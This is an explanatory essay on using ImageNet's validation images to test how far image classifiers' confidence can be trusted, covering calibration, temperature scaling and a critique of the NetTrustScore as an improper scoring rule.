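# ImageNet as a test of classifier trust, and the limits of testing on a sample of its images

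## ImageNet, its validation images, and the confidence of a classifier

ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million photographs in about 20,000 categories, which a group at Princeton University began to assemble in the late 2000s. Computer vision researchers use it mostly to train and compare image classifiers, programs that take a picture and name the object in it. They usually compare how often classifiers are right. But a classifier also attaches a probability to each answer, and some researchers use the same photographs, sometimes only a few thousand of them, to test whether that probability can be trusted. The conclusions they can draw depend on how the photographs were labeled and on what the probability measures.

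### How the photographs got their labels

The categories come from WordNet, a database that groups English words of the same meaning into "synsets" (synonym sets) and arranges these in a hierarchy, such as from canine to dog to working dog to husky. WordNet has about 80,000 noun synsets. Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009) set out in *ImageNet* to illustrate most of them with an average of 500 to 1,000 clean images each.

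They began by searching for the words of each synset on several image search engines. An engine returns at most a thousand or so pictures per query, so they also tried variants (for "whippet", also "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound") and translations into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. This produced over 10,000 candidates per synset on average, but only about one search result in ten showed what the synset described.

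Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, sorted the images. They saw a batch of candidates next to the definition of the synset and marked the images that contained it. Several workers voted on each image, and the number of votes depended on the difficulty of the category. At least ten workers voted on a first batch in each synset, and Deng and colleagues used those votes to estimate how reliable a given tally was. Two votes in favour and none against made it 97% likely that an image showed a cat, but only 83% likely that it showed a Burmese cat, so Burmese cats needed more votes. A separate group of people then checked images from randomly chosen synsets and found that, on average, 99.7% of the images were labelled correctly.

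The workers behind that figure judged only whether a Burmese cat was in the picture. Nobody asked them what else was there, or whether the cat was the main thing in it. When a picture shows several objects, the choice of label is therefore often arbitrary. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) traces the choice in most cases to the search query that retrieved the picture.

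### The contest and its validation set

ImageNet became a common benchmark through an annual contest, the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge, which ran from 2010 to 2017. Its organisers cut ImageNet's categories down to 1,000 classes, none of which contains another, so a list that includes "German shepherd" cannot also include "dog". The list has not changed since 2012, and most people now use "ImageNet" to mean that year's version, ImageNet-1k. It has 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images (50 for each class) and 100,000 test images.

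Each image carries one label because labelling every class would have cost too much, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). Asking about every class in every training image would have taken well over a billion yes-or-no questions, before any repeat votes. The organisers recognised that a picture labelled "strawberry" may also show an apple, and that a classifier has no basis for choosing which of the two to name. They therefore let each classifier give five answers and counted the image as correct if the label was among them. Top-5 accuracy is the share of images counted as correct in this way, while top-1 accuracy is the share for which the classifier's first answer matches the label.

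*Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, reports that the contest's winning top-5 error, the forgiving measure, fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 16.4% in 2012, when the neural network AlexNet won, and to 2.25% in 2017. A trained human has an error rate of about 5% on the same task. The organisers ended the contest because there was so little left to gain.

The ImageNet organisers never published the labels of the 100,000 test images. During the contest, entrants sent in their answers and the organisers scored them. The 50,000 validation images came with public labels because entrants needed something on which to tune their systems. Anyone can score a classifier on these images, and people do. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) observes that most papers both developed and tested their models on the validation set, and it uses "validation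 set" and "test set" as synonyms for ImageNet. The usual rule in machine learning is to keep the two apart, so that the final score comes from images that played no part in any design decision. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) therefore objects that years of tuning on the validation images have spoiled them as a measure of how classifiers do on new ones.

Researchers still report top-1 accuracy on the validation set nine years after the contest ended. Volkov and colleagues call it the most universally reported figure in visual recognition, and recent papers support this. *ViT-5* (2026) presents a new network with 86.0% top-1 accuracy, against 85.5% and 85.4% for the best earlier networks of two kinds. The difference between 86.0% and 85.5% is 250 of the 50,000 validation images. *VisionHOPE* (2026), from September, also uses top-1 accuracy to compare its own design with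 a long list of earlier ones.

The reason is mostly that there are so many earlier results to compare against. *Interpolation between Convolution and Attention via K-Nearest Neighbors* (2026) justifies its use of ImageNet-1k by the direct comparison it allows with prior work across methods and institutions. *RSI-Atlas* (2026) maps 90 papers on ImageNet-1k classification, with 453 citations among them, and identifies a chain of eleven network designs from 2021 to 2024 whose inventors all evaluated them on this dataset. A newcomer who reports some other figure cannot compare it with these results. Published scores also vary enough to be informative: *MAPS* (2026) lists 56.52% for AlexNet, 76.13% for ResNet-50 (a 50-layer relative of the 2015 winner, and still a common point of reference) and 84.06% for the more recent ConvNeXt-Base.

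### From scores to confidence

Top-1 accuracy uses only the name of the class that a network puts first. Inside the network there is more. For each image it computes one number per class, a score (or logit) that can be positive or negative and has no fixed scale. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. With K classes and scores z₁ to z_K, the probability of class k is

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\exp(z_1) + \dots + \exp(z_K)}$$

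The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the terms add up to 1. Suppose a network knows only three classes and gives a photograph the scores 3, 1.5 and 0.5:

| Class | Score | exp(score) | Probability | Probability if all scores double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| strawberry | 3.0 | 20.09 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| fig | 1.5 | 4.48 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| pomegranate | 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.06 | 0.01 |

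The network's answer is "strawberry", and its confidence in that answer is the largest probability, 0.77. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) defines confidence this way, as does most later work. Other definitions exist, but this one requires no extra computation.

In the last column of the table, doubling every score leaves the answer the same but raises the confidence from 0.77 to 0.95, so the confidence can't be taken at face value. Two networks can give the same answer for every image, and so have identical top-1 accuracy, while one reports much higher confidence. Training does little to prevent this. Guo and colleagues point out that once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can still reduce the quantity that training minimises by becoming more confident. Softmax also provides no way to reject an image. Its probabilities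 always add up to 1, so this three-class network would have to classify even a photograph of a bicycle as some kind of fruit.

### Calibration and ranking

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. In the standard example, from Guo and colleagues, if a classifier gives 100 answers with a confidence of 0.8 each, 80 should be right. Formally, the probability that an answer is right, given confidence p, must equal p for every value of p.

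Nobody can check this condition directly, because confidence is continuous and hardly any two images receive the same value. The usual solution is to group answers into bins, such as those with confidence between 0.8 and 0.9. If the answers in that bin have an average confidence of 0.85 and 75% of them are right, the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.10. The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average of these gaps over all bins, with each bin weighted by its share of the answers. A perfectly calibrated classifier would have an ECE of zero.

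Calibration is easy to confuse with being more confident when right than when wrong. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, illustrate the difference with two imaginary stock-market forecasters. Model A is right 95% of the time and always reports a confidence of 0.95, so it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify which forecasts are wrong. Model B is right only 40% of the time, and it reports 0.6 whenever it is right and 0.4 whenever it is wrong. Its calibration is very poor (the gap is 0.4 in both groups, so the ECE is 0.4), yet an investor who ignores every forecast with a confidence of 0.4 will never lose money.

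Model B ranks its answers well by confidence. Galil and colleagues measure ranking by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Model B scores 1, and model A scores 0.5, the same as chance, because every comparison is a tie. Someone who wants to pass doubtful images to a human needs good ranking, while someone who uses the probabilities to calculate the expected harm from mistakes needs good calibration.

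Improving a classifier's calibration does not always improve its ranking. The most common repair for calibration, temperature scaling, divides all of a network's scores by a single number, chosen to bring confidence and accuracy closer together on some held-out images. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) reports that on two other image collections, CIFAR-10 and Stanford Cars, this lowered the calibration error but brought the classifiers no closer to an ideal ranking. Galil and colleagues found that it improved the ranking of ImageNet classifiers in most cases. Ranking can change because dividing the scores can change which of two images has the higher confidence, even though it never changes the classifier's answer for either image. For example, if one image has scores of 2, 0 and 0 and another has scores of 1.5, 0 and −10, the second has the higher confidence,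 0.82 against 0.79. Dividing all the scores by 0.5 gives the first the higher confidence, 0.96 against 0.95.

### Sample, validation set and population

A classifier's accuracy, calibration and ranking all depend on the set of images used to measure them. "ResNet-50 was right on three quarters of these 2,500 images" describes a sample. "ResNet-50 is right on 76.13% of the validation set" describes all 50,000 images, of which it classifies 38,065 correctly. "ResNet-50 recognises about three quarters of the objects people photograph" describes a population that nobody could collect.

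The step from a sample to the validation set is the safer one. The other 47,500 images are already labeled, so anyone who doubts a result from the sample can run the classifier on the rest. If a researcher draws the sample at random, the two results differ only by chance, and statistics has good tools for estimating the likely size of this sampling error. However, a random sample of 2,500 contains only two or three images per class on average, which matters to anyone who wants results for a single class, such as strawberries.

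The step to the population is of another kind. Recht and colleagues write it as a relation between two error rates. For a classifier f and a test set S of images x with labels y, the test error is the share of S that f gets wrong. The population error is the probability that f gets a new image wrong when that image comes from the underlying distribution D:

$$L_S(f) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(x,y)\in S} \mathbb{1}[f(x)\neq y], \qquad L_D(f) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}[f(x)\neq y]$$

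Researchers compute the test error and hope that it is close to the population error. If S were a random draw from D, and f had been built without using S, the gap would again be only sampling error, which is small with 50,000 images. Neither condition quite holds, because designers tune their networks on the validation images and D is hard to define. Nearly all the validation images come from one photo-sharing site, Flickr, where they were found with particular search terms and then selected by particular voters. Roughly one class in ten is a breed of dog, a larger share than in most photo albums. Recht and colleagues concede that researchers usually lack a precise definition of the distribution behind a dataset, so there is no agreed population for a claim about "images in general".

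Researchers disagree about how much a test of trust on these images can show. Wong, Wang and Hryniowski (2020), in *How Much Can We Really Trust You?*, compared four networks on 2,500 ImageNet images, assuming that a few thousand were enough. Their score rewards confidence in right answers and penalises it in wrong ones. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, hold that the usual estimates of calibration error are biased when they are computed from small samples. Volkov and colleagues think the problem is the labels, which need repair before anyone reads much into a score. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, go further, denying that any benchmark of this sort can support claims about general visual ability.

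## Scoring trust on 2,500 ImageNet images

Wong, Wang and Hryniowski, of the University of Waterloo in Canada and the local company DarwinAI, wanted a single number for how far people can trust a neural network. They had in mind uses in medicine, finance and cars, where regulators as well as developers would need to understand the number. Most earlier methods judged one prediction at a time. Some estimated how uncertain a prediction was, without regard to whether it later proved right. Another compared the classifier's answer with the most similar training examples, which took a very large number of distance calculations. The researchers wanted a measure that users could interpret and that was simple enough to recompute regularly, so that an operator would notice when changes in the incoming data had made a network unreliable.

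### Two questions about confidence

Wong and colleagues began with a thought experiment in which an oracle who knows the answer to every question watches an actor respond and decides how much to trust the actor. They assume that the oracle's trust falls as the actor becomes more confident in wrong answers or less confident in right ones.

They cite psychology experiments in support. In a 2019 study by Tenney and others, participants assessed people who were overconfident or cautious, then learned how well those people had done. The participants rated the overconfident people less favourably and avoided them as collaborators, particularly when the facts had contradicted a claim. They also rated cautious people below more confident ones. Two studies from 2007 and 2008 found that confident people became less believable once they turned out to be wrong.

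These experiments measure how people feel about a speaker, and they support the assumption about overconfidence better than the one about hesitation. A doctor who thinks a diagnosis is 60% likely, and says so, has done nothing wrong. Yet an oracle that knows the diagnosis is correct will trust her less than it trusts a colleague who claimed certainty on the same evidence. The 2007 study is called *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, and a calibrated witness is sometimes hesitant about an answer that turns out to be right.

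### From one answer to a whole network

The basic measure is question-answer trust. For an image x with correct label z, to which the network gives the answer y with confidence C(y|x), it is

$$Q_z(x,y)=\begin{cases} C(y|x)^{\alpha} & \text{if } y=z\\ (1-C(y|x))^{\beta} & \text{if } y\neq z\end{cases}$$

The result lies between 0 and 1. The exponent α controls the reward for confidence in right answers, and β controls the penalty for confidence in wrong ones. Wong and colleagues set both to 1, so the answer "strawberry" at a confidence of 0.77 scores 0.77 if the label is strawberry and 0.23 if it is anything else. A wrong answer at a confidence of 0.3 scores 0.7, more than a right answer at 0.6, which scores 0.6. Wong and colleagues suggest a larger β for uses such as clinical decision support, where a mistake can harm a patient.

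The other measures summarise question-answer trust over many images. The trust density is the distribution of these scores within one class, drawn as a smooth curve. The researchers draw it by replacing each image's score with a small bell curve and adding the curves together. Each bell has a width of 0.5/√N for a class with N images, or about 0.07 for 50 images. A curve concentrated near 1 indicates that the network has high confidence when it is right about that class and low confidence when it is wrong.

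The trust spectrum reduces each of these curves to its average, so that every class z has one number, T(z). The NetTrustScore is the average of those numbers, with each class weighted by P(z), the probability that it occurs:

$$T=\sum_z P(z)\,T(z)$$

If each class's weight is its share of the test images, the NetTrustScore is the average question-answer trust of all the images.

*Where Does Trust Break Down?* (Hryniowski, Wang and Wong, 2020), a follow-up by the same group, arranged the scores in a trust matrix with one row per label and one column per answer. Each cell holds the average question-answer trust of the images with that label and that answer. Right answers lie on the diagonal, and a low value elsewhere marks two classes that the network confuses with high confidence. The paper also split each class's trust density into separate curves for right and wrong answers.

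Both papers define a class's trust density over the images a network assigns to that class, but the follow-up plots it for the images labelled "monitor". Grouping by the network's answer shows how much to trust a network when it answers "monitor", while grouping by label shows how well it handles pictures of monitors. The average over all the images is the same either way.

### The four networks

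Wong and colleagues tried the measures on four well-known networks. Three of them, MobileNet-V1, MobileNet-V2 and ShuffleNet-V2, are small networks designed for efficiency. The fourth, ResNet-50, has 7 to 18 times as many parameters, the numbers a network adjusts during training. They measured a network's confidence as its softmax output for the class it chose.

The test set was "2500 different natural images from the ImageNet dataset". Neither paper explains how the researchers chose them, or whether they came from the validation set. ResNet-50's accuracy on them was 75.6%, close to its 76.13% on the whole validation set. A random draw would probably give a similar figure, but other ways of choosing might too. A random draw would have left only two or three images per class, which is very few for drawing a curve. The researchers may instead have used all the validation images from 50 classes,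 which would total 2,500, but this is a guess.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Accuracy | Mean confidence when right | Mean confidence when wrong | NetTrustScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V1 | 3.26 | 64.5% | 0.839 | 0.515 | 0.713 |
| ShuffleNet-V2 | 1.32 | 66.1% | 0.839 | 0.502 | 0.723 |
| MobileNet-V2 | 2.29 | 68.7% | 0.845 | 0.493 | 0.739 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.65 | 75.6% | 0.887 | 0.565 | 0.776 |

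ResNet-50 has the highest NetTrustScore, which the researchers attribute to its higher accuracy and its high confidence in its right answers. It leads MobileNet-V2 by 6.9 percentage points in accuracy but only 3.7 points (0.037) in NetTrustScore, which they explain by its greater confidence in its mistakes. They particularly praise MobileNet-V2 for having the widest gap between its confidence when right and when wrong. They also consider the small networks "quite comparable" to ResNet-50 in trustworthiness, since MobileNet-V1 trails it by 11 points in accuracy but only 6.3 in NetTrustScore. They give no error margins for these figures.

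The trust spectra vary more across classes than the overall scores do across networks. All four networks score very low on "screen" and "monitor", perhaps partly because the two labels overlap so much in meaning. Scores for "teapot" are fairly high but vary a good deal between networks, and those for "pop bottle" range from 0.56 to 0.66. The networks differ most on "hammer", where ResNet-50 scores well above the others. MobileNet-V2 and ShuffleNet-V2 have almost the same average for "hammer", but MobileNet-V2's scores gather at both ends of the scale while ShuffleNet-V2's lie mostly in the middle. This difference is the paper's best argument for looking at the densities as well as the averages.

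Hryniowski and colleagues looked more closely at ResNet-50 and MobileNet-V2. On images labelled "monitor", ResNet-50's right answers mostly had moderate confidence. Its wrong answers fell into two groups, one with very high confidence and one with about the same confidence as the right answers. In the trust matrix, they marked ResNet-50's confusion of a switch with a street sign as a confident mistake, and its confusion of a water bottle with a laptop as a hesitant one. They propose collecting more data to address the confident mistakes and adding another classifier to resolve the hesitant ones.

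### What the NetTrustScore is made of

With both exponents at 1, anyone can rebuild the NetTrustScore from the other columns of the table. Let a be the accuracy, C₁ the mean confidence when right and C₀ the mean confidence when wrong. Then

$$T = a\,C_1 + (1-a)(1-C_0)$$

For ResNet-50 this gives 0.756 × 0.887 + 0.244 × 0.435 = 0.777, which matches the published 0.776 up to rounding. The other three rows also match.

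Accuracy plays a large part in the result. If MobileNet-V1 had ResNet-50's accuracy but kept its own two mean confidences, its NetTrustScore would rise from 0.713 to 0.753, more than halfway to ResNet-50's. The four networks also rank in the same order by accuracy as by NetTrustScore. TechTalks' *How do you measure trust in deep learning?* (2020), an article for general readers, explains that question-answer trust is not about how many predictions are right, which is true for a single answer but not for the average.

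The formula also shrinks differences in accuracy. If the two mean confidences stay fixed, each extra point of accuracy adds only C₁ + C₀ − 1 points to the score, which is 0.35 for MobileNet-V1. Its 11-point deficit in accuracy alone would put it about 4 points behind ResNet-50. The actual gap is 6.3 points, more than the accuracy deficit alone would produce, so it is weak evidence that small networks are nearly as trustworthy as ResNet-50.

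The same columns show whether a network is overconfident on average, meaning that its mean confidence over all answers, aC₁ + (1 − a)C₀, is higher than its accuracy, a. The two are equal for a calibrated network.

| Network | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V1 | 72.4% | 64.5% | 7.9 |
| ShuffleNet-V2 | 72.5% | 66.1% | 6.4 |
| MobileNet-V2 | 73.5% | 68.7% | 4.8 |
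| ResNet-50 | 80.8% | 75.6% | 5.2 |

All four networks were overconfident on these images. The differences between their average confidence and accuracy are lower limits for the expected calibration error (ECE). The ECE counts both overconfidence and underconfidence, but in an overall average, overconfidence in one bin can cancel underconfidence in another.

ResNet-50 and MobileNet-V2 are about equally overconfident, which seems to conflict with the researchers' remark that ResNet-50 is "significantly more overconfident" when it is wrong. ResNet-50 is more confident when wrong, but that doesn't show that it is more overconfident. Even a perfectly calibrated classifier gets a tenth of its 90%-confidence answers wrong, so a network accurate enough to justify many such answers will still have a high mean confidence on its few mistakes.

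### The confidence that maximises the score

A measure of trust ought to be highest when the reported confidence is correct. Suppose that an answer is right with probability p and the reported confidence is c. With both exponents at 1, the expected question-answer trust is

$$p\,c+(1-p)(1-c) = (1-p)+(2p-1)\,c$$

The expected score is a straight line in c. When p is above 0.5 the line slopes upwards, so the best report is c = 1, even if p is only slightly above 0.5. A forecaster who believes that p is 0.7 can expect a score of 0.58 by reporting 0.7, but 0.70 by reporting 1. When p is below 0.5 the line slopes downwards, and the best report is the lowest one possible.

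Raising every confidence to 1 is therefore not always the best policy. Suppose a classifier is right with probability 0.9 on half of its images and 0.3 on the other half. It averages 0.70 if it reports these probabilities as its confidence, but only 0.60, its accuracy, if it always reports certainty. The formula gives the highest average, 0.80, when the classifier exaggerates in both directions, reporting certainty on the easy half and almost no confidence on the hard half.

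This can distort comparisons between networks. Suppose two imaginary networks are both right on 75.6% of the images, like ResNet-50. One assigns a confidence of 0.756 to every image. It is perfectly calibrated, but its NetTrustScore is 0.631, lower than that of any network in the study. The other assigns a confidence of 1 to every image and scores 0.756, ahead of MobileNet-V2. Neither network's confidence helps anyone find its mistakes, but the one whose confidence exceeds its accuracy by 24 points scores much higher.

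A larger β, which the researchers suggest for clinical use, worsens the problem by increasing the advantage of claiming certainty. Squaring the score of wrong answers (β = 2, with α still 1) cuts the trust in a wrong answer at a confidence of 0.5 from 0.5 to 0.25. A wrong answer at a confidence of 1 already scored zero, so its score doesn't change. With p = 0.7, reporting 0.7 now scores 0.52 on average and claiming certainty still scores 0.70, so the advantage grows from 0.12 to 0.18.

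Exponents below 1 help, but not enough. With α = β = 1/2, the expected score is p√c + (1 − p)√(1 − c). Setting its derivative to zero gives the best report:

$$c=\frac{p^2}{p^2+(1-p)^2}$$

For p = 0.7 this is 0.49/0.58, or about 0.84. In general, if both exponents equal a number a below 1, the power of 2 in this formula becomes 1/(1 − a), which is greater than 1, so the best report always exaggerates. As a approaches zero, the exaggeration shrinks, but the score also becomes less useful because almost every answer receives a trust close to 1.

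Unequal exponents cannot solve the problem either. For c = p to be the best report, the derivative of the expected score must be zero there, which requires

$$\alpha\,p^{\alpha}=\beta\,(1-p)^{\beta}$$

As p increases, the left side rises and the right side falls, so they can be equal for at most one value of p. No choice of α and β makes a truthful report the best one for every p.

### Proper scoring rules

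Statisticians who evaluate weather forecasts met this problem long ago. A scoring rule assigns a number to a forecast once the outcome is known. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if forecasters can do no better, in expectation, than to report what they believe. Write S(P, Q) for the expected score of a forecaster who reports the distribution P and believes Q, with higher scores better. The rule is proper if

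$$S(Q,Q)\ge S(P,Q)\quad\text{for all } P \text{ and } Q$$

and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when P = Q. They trace the idea back at least to 1952 and the term to 1968. Recent work on classifiers keeps the same condition. *Minimal Superior Penalties* (2026), for example, states it for tasks in which each item has exactly one correct class, as ImageNet-1k assumes.

Question-answer trust with both exponents at 1 is equivalent to a well-known improper scoring rule, the absolute error. The trust is 1 − |c − r|, where c is the confidence and r is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. *Properization* (Brehmer and Gneiting, 2018) uses the absolute error as its opening example of an improper rule for yes-or-no events, because the forecast that minimises the expected error is always 0 or 1. The paper's general repair is to score each forecast as if the forecaster had already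 replaced it with the best possible report. Applied to the absolute error, this produces the misclassification rate. For a classifier with two classes, that rate is one minus the accuracy, so it depends only on which side of one half the confidence was on.

The two most common strictly proper rules are the Brier score and the logarithmic score. For an image with probabilities p₁ to p_K, let y_j be 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. With lower scores better,

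$$\text{Brier}=\sum_{j=1}^{K}(p_j-y_j)^2,\qquad \text{logarithmic}=-\ln p_{\text{label}}$$

Both scores also work for the simpler question of whether an answer is right. The Brier score is then (c − r)², half the sum over the two outcomes. The logarithmic score is −ln c for a right answer and −ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. The table compares the expected scores of an answer that is right with probability 0.7.

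| Reported confidence | Trust, exponents 1 (higher is better) | Trust, exponents 1/2 (higher is better) | Brier (lower is better) | Logarithmic (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.707 | 0.250 | 0.693 |
| 0.70 | 0.580 | 0.750 | **0.210** | **0.611** |
| 0.84 | 0.636 | **0.762** | 0.230 | 0.672 |
| 0.90 | 0.660 | 0.759 | 0.250 | 0.765 |
| 1.00 | **0.700** | 0.700 | 0.300 | infinite |

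Only the Brier and logarithmic scores are best at 0.70. They differ mainly in how they treat extreme mistakes. As *Strictly proper scoring rules for node selection tasks on graphs* (2026) notes, the Brier score never exceeds 2, while the logarithmic score has no upper limit and depends only on the probability of the true class. An image whose labelled class gets a probability of one in a million adds 13.8 to the logarithmic total, as much as 39 images whose labelled class gets 0.7. A few mislabelled pictures can therefore distort an average logarithmic score. The Brier score is less vulnerable to them, but readers have to check which version is being reported. *Minimal Superior Penalties* notes that some researchers divide the sum by the number of classes, which on ImageNet-1k makes the result a thousand times smaller.

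*Superior Scoring Rules for Probabilistic Evaluation of Single-Label Multi-Class Classification Tasks* (Ahmadian, Ghatee and Wahlström, 2024) points out that both proper rules sometimes give a wrong answer a better score than a right one, which some users dislike. Suppose there are three classes and the first is correct. The probabilities 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33 give the right answer and a Brier score of 0.65. The probabilities 0.49, 0.51 and 0 give the wrong answer and a better score, 0.52. The paper adds a penalty for wrong answers that removes such cases, and proves that the penalised rules are still strictly proper. A developer can therefore have every right answer outscore every wrong one without adopting a rule that favours exaggeration. Question-answer trust does not guarantee that right answers outscore wrong ones, since it scores the right answer in this example at 0.34 and the wrong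 one at 0.49.

Like the NetTrustScore, a proper score usually improves when a network becomes more accurate, so it doesn't measure trustworthiness alone. Its advantage is that, at a given probability of being right, exaggerating the confidence doesn't improve the score on average.

### The authors' reservations

Wong and colleagues describe their measures as "by no means perfect" and hope that they will lead to better ones. They also note that the softmax output is only one possible measure of confidence, and that their formulas could use others, including recalibrated values that match the true rate of correct answers more closely. *Counterfactual Gradients-based Quantification of Prediction Trust in Neural Networks* (2024) criticizes softmax more strongly and argues that training teaches a network to find the right class, not the right probability. It replaces the softmax output with GradTrust,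 a measure calculated from the network's gradients (how its output responds to small changes inside it).

Improving a network's confidences does not change the formula, and it can lower the score. If a network reports 0.9 for answers that are right 70% of the time, recalibration lowers the confidence to 0.7, and the expected trust in those answers falls from 0.66 to 0.58. For answers that are right less than half the time, lowering an excessive confidence raises the score. Recalibration can therefore move the NetTrustScore up or down, depending on the mix of images, so the direction of the change can't be used to tell whether calibration has improved. Wong and his co-authors do not explain why a trust score should fall when confidence becomes more accurate.

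A better defence, which they don't make, is that nobody trained these four networks to maximise the NetTrustScore. Softmax outputs are not strategic, so the comparison with a forecaster who misreports their beliefs may seem irrelevant. But networks differ in how overconfident they are for other reasons, such as how long training continued after they had learned to classify nearly all the training images, and the NetTrustScore counts part of that difference as trust. The defence also fails once someone uses the score to choose between training methods.

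### Later uses of the score

In *Insights into Fairness through Trust*, the same three researchers (Wong, Hryniowski and Wang, 2020) soon applied the measures to a small network they had trained to predict which credit card customers in Taiwan would default. It had an accuracy of 0.709 and a NetTrustScore of 0.618. Average trust was 0.734 for right answers and 0.335 for wrong ones, and they concluded from this gap that the model was "quite overconfident". But their figures imply a mean confidence of 0.714, only 0.5 percentage points above the accuracy. Every two-class model also shows a gap of this kind, because its chosen answer always has a confidence of at least 0.5, which makes trust at least 0.5 for right answers and at most 0.5 for wrong ones. They also found that trust was 3.6% lower for customers over 50 than for those in their twenties, which they treat as a possible bias. Since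 the score depends so much on accuracy, this could reflect a difference in accuracy alone.

In medical research, He, Xi and colleagues (2021), including Wong, also used the score in *Performance or Trust?* to compare two ways of training a network to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. For networks first trained on unlabelled X-rays, the standard method gave a trust score of 0.879, and a method that maximises the area under the ROC curve gave 0.937. The researchers concluded that developers no longer have to sacrifice trust for performance. The two networks detected almost the same share of COVID-19 cases, 92.4% with the standard method and 91.9% with the other, so the difference in trust score came from confidence. The second network's confidence might have better distinguished right answers from wrong ones, or the network might only have been more confident overall. The paper also reports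 precision, sensitivity and the area under the curve, but these measures can't show which explanation is correct.

That trust score covers only the 200 test images that show COVID-19. A classifier that called every X-ray positive with complete certainty would score a perfect 1 on them. *Towards Trustworthy Healthcare AI* (2022), also on chest X-rays, averages over positive images in the same way. The researchers also choose a decision threshold on separate images and rescale the outputs so that the threshold falls at 0.5. If the threshold is 0.2, an output just above 0.2 becomes a confidence just above 0.5. The rescaled number is no longer meant as a probability, so there is no reason to expect it to match the rate of right answers. *A Trustworthy Framework for Medical Image Analysis with Deep Learning* (2022) builds the same rescaling into general software for medical images.

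Other researchers have used the measures closer to their original form. *A deep learning model for burn depth classification using ultrasound imaging* (2022) reports the trust densities, the trust spectrum and the NetTrustScore for a classifier of burns. *Airway Skill Assessment with Spatiotemporal Attention Mechanisms Using Human Gaze* (2025) applies them, with both exponents at 1, to a network that assesses clinicians' skill. Yanik (2025) offers *TrustPy*, a Python package for checking models before deployment, and asks its users to cite the 2020 paper.

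The most ambitious use of the NetTrustScore is by Bravo-Rocca, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Human-in-the-loop online multi-agent approach to increase trustworthiness in ML models*. They chose the score because it is simple, easy to interpret and quick to compute. They tested their system on images of digits and clothing with added noise or altered contrast. In each round, the system selects images with doubtful predictions, a person labels 15 of them, and the system retrains the network. Over 20 rounds, accuracy and NetTrustScore both rose more than when the person labelled randomly chosen images.

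The experiment also shows a limit to the regular monitoring Wong and colleagues had hoped for. The NetTrustScore requires the correct label for every image, but a network in use receives unlabelled images. Bravo-Rocca and colleagues therefore use a different score, based on the distance to similar training examples, to find doubtful predictions, and calculate the NetTrustScore only on labelled test images. In their formal description, however, the system maximises the NetTrustScore as its reward. A system that maximised this reward without constraint would learn to push its confidence towards 0 or 1.

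## What tests on most of the validation set found about confidence

ImageNet suits the study of confidence mainly because of its size. A network as accurate as ResNet-50 makes about 11,000 mistakes on 45,000 validation images, compared with about 600 on 2,500, so researchers can study in detail how confident it was when it was wrong. Developers have also published hundreds of networks trained on the same 1,000 classes, which researchers can compare without training their own. A pattern that appears in dozens of networks from different laboratories is unlikely to be an accident of one training run.

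Four studies used half of the validation set or more. Guo and colleagues tested two networks in 2017. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) covered a much wider range of networks. Galil and colleagues compared 523 classifiers in 2023, and *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) examined more recent designs. Each study set aside some images for adjusting the networks' confidence and measured calibration on the rest.

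| Study | Networks tested on ImageNet | Images for adjusting confidence | Images for testing | Bins for the ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | 2 | 25,000 | 25,000 | 15 |
| Minderer and colleagues | 180 | 10,000 | 40,000 | 100 |
| Galil and colleagues | 523 | 5,000 | 45,000 | 15 |
| Hekler and colleagues | 6 | 5,000 | 45,000 | 15 |

### Overconfidence and temperature scaling

Guo and colleagues tested two of the best network designs of their time, DenseNet-161 and ResNet-152, and found expected calibration errors of 6.28% and 5.48%. The four networks in the Waterloo study were overconfident by a similar amount, 5 to 8 points, on 2,500 images.

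To repair the problem, Guo and colleagues introduced temperature scaling. If T is the temperature, the number that divides all the scores, the new confidence is

$$\hat{q}=\max_k \frac{\exp(z_k/T)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp(z_j/T)}$$

A temperature above 1 lowers the confidence, and a temperature below 1 raises it. For the photograph with scores of 3 for strawberry, 1.5 for fig and 0.5 for pomegranate, a temperature of 1.5 lowers the confidence in "strawberry" from 0.77 to 0.64.

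The best temperature is the one that gives the lowest average logarithmic score on the images set aside. Suppose these include 100 photographs to which the network gives exactly the scores above, and 64 show strawberries, 24 figs and 12 pomegranates. A temperature of 1.5 is best for these photographs because it turns the scores into probabilities of 0.64, 0.24 and 0.12. In practice the scores differ from image to image, so using a single temperature for all of them is a compromise.

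Temperature scaling worked surprisingly well. Guo and colleagues compared it with more flexible methods, including histogram binning, which replaces each confidence score with the share of correct answers in its bin, and vector scaling, which gives each class its own multiplier and offset.

| Method | ECE of DenseNet-161 | ECE of ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 6.28% | 5.48% |
| Histogram binning | 4.52% | 4.36% |
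| Vector scaling | 2.24% | 2.23% |
| Temperature scaling | 1.99% | 1.86% |

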